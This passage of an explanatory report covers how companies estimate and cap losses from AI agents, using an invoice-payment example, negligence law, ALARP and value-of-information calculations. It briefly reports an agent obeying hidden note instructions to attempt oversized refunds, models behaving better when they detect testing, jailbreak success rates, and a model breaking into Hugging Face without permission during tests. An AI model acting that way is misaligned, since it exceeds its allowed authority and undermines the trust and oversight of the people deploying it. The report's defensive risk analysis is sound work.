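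The calculation assumes that the features are independent. If one cause activates all 20 together, the probability is close to 1%, so the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 10^38. It is the same mistake as assuming that two safeguards fail independently when both rely on one supplier record. The Center hopes to find connections between features in the network's structure, but it acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

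*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the Center's first experiments on the problem. Wu and Hilton gave very small language models random inputs of eight kinds and asked how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top choice. They ran each model more than 4 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities, and picked outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

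The Alignment Research Center's summary of its work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, explains why the Center still pursues the weaker approach. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A dangerous behaviour might be equally hard to trigger on purpose. The Center also concedes that the experiment was unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single word could block it. The Center's later *Competing with sampling* sets the more modest goal of matching random sampling in every case, and reports progress in 2025 on simple mathematical problems and small networks.

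Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to Wu and Hilton's problem and found that the best method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. Methods that search for a failing input often find none and return an estimate of zero. One of the extrapolation methods tends to overestimate instead, and it did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. A company deciding how cautious to be will usually prefer an overestimate, because an estimate of zero removes the failure from the expected loss, however much the failure would cost. *R-BED* therefore requires the company to report an upper limit on the remaining risk or state openly that it has no estimate.

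### Asking experts

A company that rents its model can use few of these methods, and none of them predicts how often thieves will attack. For such questions it has to rely on people's judgement, which can be collected in a structured way through *expert elicitation*. An organiser divides the scenario into steps, and the experts separately estimate the probability of each step. They then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. A scenario model combines the estimates into a probability for the whole scenario.

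SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used this approach to study criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. It connects benchmark results to probabilities by estimating how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with help from a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty. This is more informative than a benchmark score alone, but the connection is still a judgement. A model that solves hacking puzzles in a laboratory may struggle on a real network, and experts have few well-documented attacks to check their estimates against.

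Splitting the scenario into steps can show where experts disagree. Suppose the invoice company asks three fraud specialists how often someone will get a false supplier file past the agent and the clerk who reviews its work.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the agent accepts the file | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that the clerk misses it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
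| Expected diversions a year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss, at $4.5 million each | $9,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. Their average is $183,000 and the middle estimate is $90,000, with no compelling reason to prefer either. But the experts disagree about only one step, and the company can test it. If a test copy rejects 299 false files in a row, and those files resemble the ones a thief would send, the chance of accepting one is probably below 1% and Expert C's figure is no longer credible.

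Agreement among the experts also needs checking. All three put the clerk's chance of missing the file at 20%, but they may have taken the figure from the same article about fraud, in which case the company has only one piece of evidence.

### When the evidence stops applying

Every method so far assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose 1% of the company's invoices are handwritten, and the agent fails on all of them. If the test included only printed invoices, the agent could pass 2,995 trials and still fail on 1 real invoice in 100, ten times the supposed limit.

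Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a failure is. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One request had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but the most effective of 25 rewordings succeeded 19% of the time. Testing a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask in their own words. After measuring a random 30% of a collection of rewordings, they could predict the worst case among new requests fairly well, but the new requests came from the same collection.

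Attackers choose requests they think will get past a system's safeguards. A thief who learns that a clerk reviews every payment above $10,000 will ask for $9,900. *R-BED* notes that a system's safeguards can also change the rate of attempts, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against people who adapt.

Changes to the system can also invalidate old evidence. If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, the company's 2,995 trials describe an agent it no longer uses. Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so *R-BED* proposes listing, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on and how heavily it depends on each. These are the paper's default responses when a component changes.

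| How heavily the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard the evidence |
| To a relevant degree | No action | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No action | No action | Review |

A new model would invalidate the company's test of how accurately the agent reads invoices, but not its test of whether the bank enforces a payment ceiling. Evidence awaiting a retest can support the agent's existing permissions until a deadline, but not new ones. *R-BED* offers these rules only as illustrative defaults. They don't account for the combined effect of many small patches, so a company would have to set its own limit on that. The rules work only if the company finds out about changes, so its contract should require the developer to announce them.

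A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, so even a realistic test can underestimate how often the model will fail in use.

None of the methods can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has defined. Importance sampling needs a rule for recognising the failure, and experts need a scenario to judge. A company can at least check how complete its list of possible failures has been. If 5 of the 20 incidents it recorded last year were of kinds it had not listed, its total for the listed failures probably understates the overall risk. This check is much more useful for frequent, minor failures than for a disaster that has never happened.

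### Are the numbers invented?

These problems partly support Reichwein's view that companies cannot put a price on the risk from AI agents. A critic could go further and argue that the calculation is harmful. Multiplying a guessed 2% by $4.5 million gives $90,000, which looks like a measured figure, and a manager may forget that it came from a guess. An employee who wants to deploy the agent can also choose a probability that gives a convenient answer, and the arithmetic will make the choice look objective.

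The usual reply is that someone who refuses to state a probability still relies on one. Suppose a check that would prevent the diversion costs $50,000 a year, and the manager rejects it because the failure is "very unlikely". If she is comparing average costs, her decision makes sense only when the annual chance of failure is below about 1.1%. Nobody can question that figure if she never states it. Suppose she instead writes down that she expects ten attempts a year, that the agent will accept 1% of the false files, and that the clerk will miss 20% of those. A colleague can then point out that the clerk reviews 400 changes a day and probably misses more.

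The reply is persuasive when the company gives a range and explains each input. Even a wide range can be enough to settle a decision, and when it isn't, the explanation shows which input is worth testing next. The critic is right to distrust a single unexplained number, which offers neither benefit.

The reply is weaker when every input is a judgement and no affordable test would narrow the range. Experts whose estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million do not know how likely the failure is, and averaging their estimates will not change that. The company should then record the range, leave the average out of its summary, and base its precautions on the stressed loss.

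## How much evaluation the figure justifies

A company that has estimated its expected loss still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. American courts face a similar question when they judge whether a defendant was careless, and their best-known answer comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke away from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker, began to leak and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

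Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. The judge made the answer depend on the probability that a barge breaks loose (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

*B < P × L*

This is the Hand formula, though Hand put no numbers into it. Because the harbour was crowded and the work hurried, he concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. Pandya (2025) points out in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* that judges do not usually explain the formula to juries, and that Hand himself later cautioned that the factors are hard to estimate.

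For the invoice company, the three-day diversion has a 2% chance each year of costing $4.5 million, so P × L is $90,000. By Hand's reasoning, the company should buy a safeguard that removes this risk if it costs less than $90,000 a year. According to Cooter and Porat (2000), in *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, courts weigh a precaution only against the risk to other people, but the company should also count its own losses.

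### The next dollar

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the company should compare the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Suppose a check costs $60,000 a year and halves the chance of the diversion. It lowers the $90,000 expected loss by only $45,000, so on average it isn't worth buying.

The same reasoning applies to each addition to a precaution. Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* gives the example of a homeowner whose chimney sparks cause an expected $100 of damage. One coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and reduces the damage to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and reduces it to zero. The second coat is not worth buying because it saves only $10, even though the two coats together cost $60 and save $100.

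The rule is therefore to keep spending until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. Comparing total spending with total savings can hide both too much testing and too little. A $60,000 testing programme that saves $100,000 may include $30,000 of tests that save almost nothing. A company that spends $10,000 to save $100,000 may have stopped too early, because another $10,000 might have saved $50,000 more.

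Judging precautions one at a time can also mislead, because some are worth their cost only in combination. In one of Pandya's examples, a railway's trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that does $200,000 of damage. Spark arresters cost $50,000 and save $40,000, and a water tank costs $15,000 and saves $12,500, so neither is worth buying alone. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500. An alarm that detects changed bank details and a switch that halts payments could work the same way. Each does little good alone, because people need to know when to halt payments and be able to do it.

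Some expected loss remains even when a company spends exactly the right amount on precautions. The Hand formula leaves that loss with the victims, since a careful defendant owes them nothing. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that this encourages too much risky activity. For example, careful drivers have no financial reason to drive less. The invoice company should therefore count the remaining loss, including other people's share, when it decides whether to use the agent at all.

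### What a test is worth

Unlike an alarm or a payment ceiling, a test does not reduce harm by itself. If the company tests the agent and then runs it as it would have anyway, it has spent money without reducing its expected loss. A test is worth paying for only if some result would change a decision. The average gain from making a better decision is called the *value of information*. It equals the expected cost of the best choice without the test minus the expected cost of choosing after seeing the result.

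Suppose the company's 2% estimate of the yearly chance of the diversion is a weighted average of two possibilities. The company thinks the chance is probably 0.5%, but it could be 8% if corrupted supplier files get through more easily than staff believe. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $150,000 a year.

| | Chance is 0.5% | Chance is 8% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the company thinks this is | 80% | 20% | |
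| Expected loss without the safeguard | $22,500 | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cheaper choice | No safeguard | Safeguard | No safeguard |

Without a test, the company does not buy the safeguard, because it costs $150,000 and the expected loss is only $90,000. A perfect test would reveal which possibility is true. If the chance were 0.5%, the company would still not buy. If it were 8%, the company would spend $150,000 to avoid an expected loss of $360,000 and be $210,000 better off. There is a 20% chance of that result, so the test is worth 0.2 × $210,000, or $42,000, for that year.

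The value of the test depends heavily on the price of the safeguard.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Buy | $0 |
| $60,000 | Buy | $30,000 |
| $90,000 | Either | $54,000 |
| $150,000 | Don't buy | $42,000 |
| $400,000 | Don't buy | $0 |

The safeguard is worth buying at $15,000 even if the chance is 0.5%, but not at $400,000 even if the chance is 8%. The company is equally uncertain about the agent in every row, but it gains most from a test when the two choices cost about the same.

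The zero in the last row also depends on the safeguard being the only alternative to carrying on, and a company that considers too few possible responses will undervalue its tests. Suppose the company could go back to clerks, who would cost $50,000 a year more to employ than the agent costs to run. If the chance of the diversion were 8%, the total expected loss would be $579,000 a year with the agent and $443,000 with the clerks. Going back would save $86,000 after the extra wages, so the test would be worth $17,200.

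Real tests make mistakes, which lowers their value. Suppose the safeguard costs $150,000 and the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever possibility is true. The test is then worth $27,600. If it is right only 70% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the expected loss after a warning would be about $147,000, slightly less than the safeguard costs, and the company would ignore the warning.

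The $42,000 covers one year. If the result stayed valid for three years, a perfect test would be worth about three times as much, but changing the agent could make the result obsolete sooner.

### Published costs of evaluation

The company should pay no more for a test than the test is worth. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) is a useful guide to the cost of testing agents. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks, in fields that include coding and customer service, and its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. In another project, which cost $22,000, the most expensive agent setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

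At $1.84 a run, the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would cost about $5,500. The 3.3 million needed to show less than one failure a year would cost about $6 million, which is too much to spend on ordinary errors that cost $219,000 a year. An invoice could cost much more or less to process than the average benchmark task, and the company would also have to pay people to write realistic test invoices and check the grading.

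Even a cheap test wastes money if it doesn't test for the relevant failure. The company could run nearly 23,000 ordinary invoices through the agent for $42,000, but if the supplier file was intact throughout, the results would not help it decide whether the chance of the diversion is 0.5% or 8%. It would do better to spend the money on testing the agent with a corrupted copy of the file and investigating how often the real file is changed without authorisation.

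### Preventing failures or containing them

A company can reduce its expected loss by making failures rarer (prevention) or by stopping more of them before they do harm (containment). Srivastava and Sah show that a budget is best divided between the two when the last dollar spent on prevention lowers the expected loss by as much as the last dollar spent on containment. Because their formula multiplies the chance of failure by the chance that a failure does harm, this means the last dollar spent on prevention should reduce the first probability by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on containment reduces the second.

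In the lending example, cutting either the failure rate or the share of failures that do harm by a tenth would save a tenth of the $1.275 million monthly loss, or $127,500. The lender should start with whichever cut is cheaper. Human review costs $100,000 a month and reduces the share of failures that do harm from 85% to 15%, which saves $1.05 million a month. To save as much through prevention, the lender would have to reduce its failure rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

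Introducing one measure reduces the value of the other. Before the lender introduces human review, lowering the failure rate from 3% to 2% would save $425,000 a month. Afterwards it would save only $75,000, because the reviewers would already be stopping most of the failures. The lender therefore has to recalculate each time it adopts a measure.

Srivastava and Sah conclude that spending on highly automated systems should shift from improving the model to containing its failures, because containment saves more when a failure is very likely to do harm. This doesn't follow from their condition. A high chance of harm increases the saving from each percentage point cut from the failure rate, whereas the saving from each percentage point of containment depends on how often the system fails. Their estimates for Knight Capital also favor prevention, since better testing would have reduced the expected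 loss to $45 million and better oversight to $74 million.

The case for containment depends on it being cheaper, as it is in the lending example. It may often be cheaper, since a payment limit can cost much less than a better model. But Srivastava and Sah offer no data for their claim that companies spend too little on oversight.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The Hand formula treats a dollar of precaution and a dollar of expected harm as equal, but British safety law favours precaution. Many employers have a duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, interprets the case to mean that an employer may reject a safety measure only if its cost is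 grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Lack of money isn't a valid reason to reject a measure, and if several measures are reasonably practicable, the employer should choose the one that leaves the least risk.

HSE has no formula for when a cost is "grossly" disproportionate to the benefit. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb under which a company should spend up to three times the benefit to reduce risks to workers, twice the benefit to reduce low risks to the public, and ten times to reduce high ones. HSE also says that a company cannot reject a measure on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to justify falling below established good practice.

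The burden of proof differs too. In an American negligence case, the injured person usually must identify a precaution the defendant should have taken. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, shows that the minister Harold Walker refused a request to put the burden on the prosecution in criminal cases. He reasoned that employers, as part of their duty, would already have considered what was practicable.

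This changes a company's incentive to test. Suppose the $4.5 million in the invoice example represented injuries to the public instead of stolen money, and a factor of two applied. The $150,000 safeguard would prevent $90,000 of expected harm. Plain cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the company would now have to buy it, because the rule requires spending up to $180,000 to prevent that harm. If a perfect test then showed that the yearly chance was only 0.5%, the company could stop paying for the safeguard, because $150,000 is nearly seven times the $22,500 benefit. After subtracting the harm the company would then accept, the test is worth 0.8 × ($150,000 − $22,500), or $102,000, compared with $42,000 under plain cost-benefit analysis. Without the test, the British rule would require the company to spend $150,000 a year on the safeguard, whereas plain cost-benefit analysis would let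 it do nothing.

Lawyers disagree about how far the bias towards safety should go. SHP, a health and safety magazine, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act. In another article, SHP reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross-disproportion test in his lead judgment in a later case, *Baker*.

### The weld inspections

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares three approaches: an inspector examines every image for £350, the model decides alone, or, in a mixed approach, an inspector examines only the images in which the model reports one of the two most serious defects, cracking and lack of penetration (a weld that does not go deep enough). The table shows the average cost per image, including repairs and the consequences of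 missed defects.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The mixed approach is cheapest for sound welds, and the inspector is cheapest for defective ones. If the three defects are equally common, the mixed approach is best overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The team assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, so the comparison favours the inspector.

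The model correctly identified lack of penetration in all 60 test images that showed it. The researchers still allow for about a 1 in 64 chance that it would pass the next such weld as sound, because 60 successes cannot rule out occasional misses. On their assumptions, a missed weld of this kind costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds more than £1,500 per image. If further tests showed that the true chance was below roughly 1 in 300, the model would be cheaper than the inspector for these welds.

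Since more testing could reverse the choice, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for every 100 welds with this defect. It would be worth nothing for sound welds because, although the model isn't perfect on those either, no plausible test result would make another approach cheaper. The researchers conclude that companies should test where the results are most likely to improve a decision, even if they are more uncertain about the model elsewhere.

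Their rule for when to stop testing is less cautious than HSE's, although three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE. They consider the risk as low as reasonably practicable once further testing would cost more than it is worth, so they would reject an £8,000 test of the 100 welds. If HSE's factor of two applied to testing, the company would have to spend up to about £10,200, so it would have to run the test.

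### What else an evaluation buys

The value-of-information calculation covers only failures the company has already listed. A fraud investigator who spends a week attacking the agent may find one that nobody had considered. The company cannot calculate the value of that discovery in advance, but it can use its records of past exercises as a rough guide. If four exercises cost $10,000 each, and one revealed a fault that was cheap to fix and had an expected loss of $80,000 a year, the four were worth the money. The next four may find less, particularly if the investigator repeats the same attacks.

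An evaluation also produces evidence that a company can use to defend itself. In Britain, an employer accused of neglecting a safety risk can use its test records to show why it didn't do more. An American company can use its own to show that it took reasonable care. Test records can also hurt a company that found a fault and didn't fix it, but avoiding tests for that reason would leave the danger in place.

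Insurers may offer better terms to a company with good evidence. Srivastava and Sah suggest that insurers could base premiums on how likely a system's failures are to do harm, as well as on how accurate its model is. If a $30,000 evaluation reduces the invoice company's premium by $10,000, the company can treat the evaluation as costing $20,000 in its budget. It should not count the discount as a reduction in harm, because an insurer can lower its price without the system becoming safer.

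### Estimates chosen to fit the budget

The company supplies the numbers for all these calculations, so a manager who has already decided on a budget can choose estimates that justify it. If she doesn't want to pay for the test of the diversion, she can put the likelihood of the 8% case at 5% instead of 20%, which cuts the test's value from $42,000 to $10,500. A testing team that wants more money can put the likelihood at 35%, which raises the value to $73,500, and nobody can easily prove either estimate wrong.

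Banks learned from the 2008 financial crisis that people can trust a sophisticated calculation too much. Di Francesco and colleagues quote an official British review of the crisis, which found that "Mathematical sophistication ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance". British banking rules now call for people independent of a model's developers to challenge how a bank builds and uses it. The researchers recommend that safety auditors examine AI models similarly.

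An independent reviewer can expose a convenient probability without knowing the right one. HSE advises companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes, particularly when they use a calculation to "show" that they need do no more. Suppose a perfect test of the diversion would cost $20,000. It is worth buying if the likelihood of the 8% case is between about 10% and 84%. The manager who wants to avoid the test would have to defend a figure below 10%, and the reviewer can ask what evidence she has for it.

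Independent review works less well when the evidence is thin or the reviewer depends on the company for next year's contract. An insurer could choose the reviewer instead, though it would care mainly about the losses its policy covers. A reviewer may also check the probabilities carefully but still overlook an option the manager left out, such as going back to clerks.

The company can help the reviewer by writing down, before the test, what it will do after each possible result. If the manager cannot name a result that would lead her to buy the safeguard or hold back the agent, the test has no value for that decision, and the reviewer can say so before the company pays for the test.

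## Limits on what the system may do and how widely it is used

A *deployment limit* restricts what a system may do, for whom, how often or for how much money. It can bound the loss from a failure even when nobody knows how likely the failure is. The manager and the testing team might disagree about whether the yearly chance of the three-day diversion is 0.5% or 8%, but they should find it easier to agree on how much money the agent can misdirect, because the company decides that itself.

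### The loss bound

For a system that moves money, the bound is

*loss ≤ value the system can move per hour × hours until someone stops it*

The $9 million in the diversion equals 72 hours of the invoice agent's normal payments, at $125,000 an hour. That rate is not a cap, so a faulty agent that added a zero to every invoice could keep paying until the company's account was empty.

Suppose the company's bank agrees to send no more than $50,000 a day in total to accounts whose details have recently changed.

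| | No cap | Cap of $50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Money diverted in three days | $9 million | $150,000 |
| Stressed loss, after recovering half | $4.5 million | $75,000 |
| Expected loss if the yearly chance is 2% | $90,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected loss if the yearly chance is 8% | $360,000 | $6,000 |

The cap makes the argument about probability largely irrelevant. Without it, a test that could tell 0.5% from 8% was worth $42,000, because the result would determine whether to buy a $150,000 safeguard. With the cap, the safeguard isn't worth buying at either probability, so the test has no value for that decision.

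The company can also work backwards from the loss it could survive. If it could bear $300,000, expects staff to notice within three days and would recover half the money, it can set the cap at $200,000 a day. If staff might take a week, the cap has to be about $86,000 a day.

Delayed payments would still cause some damage. During the diversion the bank would block about 8,850 payments, leaving the suppliers unpaid. If each late payment cost the company a $15 fee, the fees would total about $133,000, more than the $75,000 in stolen money that it would never recover. Staff would probably notice well before the third day, though, because at the agent's usual pace the bank would start blocking payments within half an hour.

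The formula counts only the money that the system moves. It doesn't cover a supplier that goes out of business while waiting to be paid, or a confidential file that the agent emails to a stranger.

### Enforcing the cap

The $75,000 figure holds only if something outside the model enforces the cap and the failure runs through changed bank details.

An instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough, because a forged email that fools the agent might also get it to ignore the instruction. *R-BED* illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent that may issue refunds up to a threshold. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a note make the agent attempt a larger refund. The designers then add a check on the company's server. The agent still attempts the forbidden refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through.

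A check that held in all sixty attempts could still fail about 6% of the time. If the invoice company's cap failed in 6% of diversions, the expected loss would be about $6,800 a year instead of $1,500, and the worst case would again be $4.5 million. The remaining uncertainty is about a short piece of ordinary software, which engineers can read and try to break. That is much easier than predicting everything a language model might do.

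The bank also needs its own way to recognise a changed account, because if it relied on the corrupted supplier file, every diverted payment would look normal. It should compare each payment with the accounts it has paid before. It should also treat a new supplier's first payments as payments to a changed account, so that a thief cannot avoid the cap by inventing a supplier.

A thief could stay under the cap by taking $49,000 a day, which would come to $2.9 million over 60 days. A second cap of, say, $400,000 a month would limit this loss. Neither cap affects duplicate payments or misread amounts that go to a supplier's usual account, so the company would need a separate ceiling for those.

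### Permissions, copies and risk budgets

*R-BED* says designers should limit a failure's magnitude, rate, scope and duration. For the invoice agent, that could mean a ceiling on each payment, a maximum number of payments an hour, a restricted list of suppliers and an automatic stop.

Removing a permission is more drastic than capping its use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that organisations already give employees only the permissions their jobs require and don't let one person both initiate and approve an important action. Similarly, the invoice agent could be allowed to propose a change to a supplier's bank details but not to approve it. If an agent can start other agents, it should give them only permissions it has itself, or it could escape its limits by delegating.

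Developers have restricted their own systems in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that OpenAI restricted the network and tool access of GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, during testing. OpenAI later paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

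Reid and colleagues identify two features of AI agents that affect how a company should design its limits. First, agents act quickly, so a failure can spread faster than people can intervene. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a five-minute response would have been expensive, and an automatic limit would have been more useful. Second, agents can be copied, so a flaw in one can appear in every copy. If the invoice company ran ten copies of its agent, each with its own $50,000 daily cap, a shared fault could divert $500,000 a day, and the company would lose $750,000 in three days. The cap should therefore apply to the company's whole bank account.

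A *risk budget* sets a maximum for total risk and divides it into shares. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides it among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and requires corrective action when any of the three exceeds its share. The invoice company could instead divide its budget by type of failure, allowing $230,000 a year for ordinary errors and $20,000 for diversions. The cap would reduce the diversion's expected loss from $90,000, which is far over its share, to well under it.

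Banerjee and Raju define risk as average harm, which nobody can observe directly. They propose inferring it from the system's behaviour, and their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions such as well-calibrated estimates. A budget for stressed losses is easier to check because the company can add up the losses its caps would allow in a bad week.

### Reversible actions

A company can also let the system act alone only when somebody could undo the result. *R-BED* sorts an agent's actions into four classes.

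| Class | Meaning | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the system | Drafting a payment |
| R1 | Automatically reversible | Scheduling a payment for next week |
| R2 | Reversible only with effort or compensation | Paying a long-standing supplier |
| R3 | Irreversible | Paying an account the company has never used |

The company chooses the lowest class at which a person must approve each action. If it chooses R3, a clerk has to approve only payments to unfamiliar accounts, which may be few enough to check properly.

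Payments to unfamiliar accounts belong in R3 because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will go to a thief who empties the account within an hour. Most are legitimate, and the company could recover many of the others. *R-BED* also treats any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if the damage is moderate. In its refund example, showing one customer another customer's data falls into this category, because nobody can make the first customer forget it.

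A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. Suppose the company has no cap, but its bank holds every payment to a changed account for two days. If staff discover the diversion at the end of the third day, only the first day's $3 million has left, and the company loses $1.5 million instead of $4.5 million. A three-day hold would prevent the whole loss, but suppliers who had genuinely changed banks would wait three days longer for their money. A hold helps only if someone discovers the problem before the hold ends.

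### Staged release

With a staged release, a company starts with a small share of users or requests and expands if nothing goes wrong. This limits the early damage and may reveal a fault, although small stages are poor at revealing rare ones. If a failure strikes independently with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

The table applies this to a failure that strikes once in 100,000 invoices.

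| Invoices in the stage | Chance that the failure appears | Time if the agent pays every invoice | Time if it pays 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 8 hours | 1 week |
| 10,000 | About 10% | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5 weeks | 1.8 years |
| 300,000 | 95% | 14 weeks | 5.5 years |

A stage of 10,000 invoices would reveal nothing nine times out of ten, and the company would expand with the fault still present. At full volume, the failure would occur about 11 times a year. If staff notice only half of such failures, the company would need to process about 600,000 invoices for a 95% chance of detecting the fault.

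Good monitoring is not guaranteed, even in medicine. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US regulator. Only 9% of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

The three-day diversion is even less likely to show up in a pilot. If it has a 2% chance of happening each year, a 30-day pilot has about a 1 in 600 chance of including it. A thief who knows about the pilot may also wait for the full release. Some failures happen only at scale, so a trial with a handful of agents might not have revealed what hundreds did together in the Hugging Face attack.

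A pilot limits the damage while it lasts, even if it reveals nothing, but *R-BED* warns that restricting a system to a percentage of cases limits only the scale of a harm and does not block the way it happens. In its refund example, the company allows a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets but relies on server-side checks to prevent excessive refunds and leaks of customer data. Without those checks, a customer whose ticket fell within the 5% would be as exposed as in a full release.

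A pilot covering 5% of the invoice company's payments would divert $450,000 in three days, and the company would lose $225,000. With the cap on changed details, the company could run the agent at full volume and lose only $75,000. The pilot's loss could exceed $225,000 if the agent could edit the whole supplier file, because one bad edit could misdirect payments that the clerks still handle.

### Restricting who may use a system

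In September 2026 OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which put it above the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A small group of testers would get these functions first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for approved defenders, and to apply stricter refusals to accounts it considered riskier.

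Other customers would still use Astra, so the restriction partly depended on the model refusing their prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, or attempts to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automatic filters and monitors accounts, which should lower those odds, but these safeguards are still a weaker limit than a bank refusing to send the money.

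OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it released on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised security work, could use it at first, and that all approved customers in that tier were due to get access over the following weeks. Outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access, though they might steal an approved customer's account. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) mentions additional identity and account-security requirements, which address that risk.

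Anthropic sells two versions of one model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes and to some business customers through a security product. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has more safeguards. As with Astra, protection for the public version depends on how well those safeguards work.

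Restricting which customers can use a system does not prevent failures inside the company that develops it. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US government (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), about 20 in total (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). In July, Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A short customer list can reduce misuse, but a model that acts without permission needs limits on its network access and tools wherever it runs.

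### What limits cost

A limit also blocks useful work. For the invoice company, suppose legitimate payments to changed accounts usually total $30,000 a day, but exceed the $50,000 cap on one day in ten, by $20,000 on average. On those days a clerk handles 20 invoices at $15 each, which costs about $11,000 a year. The cap reduces the expected loss by $88,500 a year if the chance of the diversion is 2%, and by about $22,000 if it is 0.5%, so it is worth having in both cases.

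A cap of $20,000 would be too tight. The clerk would have to handle at least ten invoices on an ordinary day, which would cost about $55,000 a year, while the expected loss would fall by only another $900. The company still needs a rough probability to make this comparison, unless the cap costs almost nothing or the uncapped loss would ruin it.

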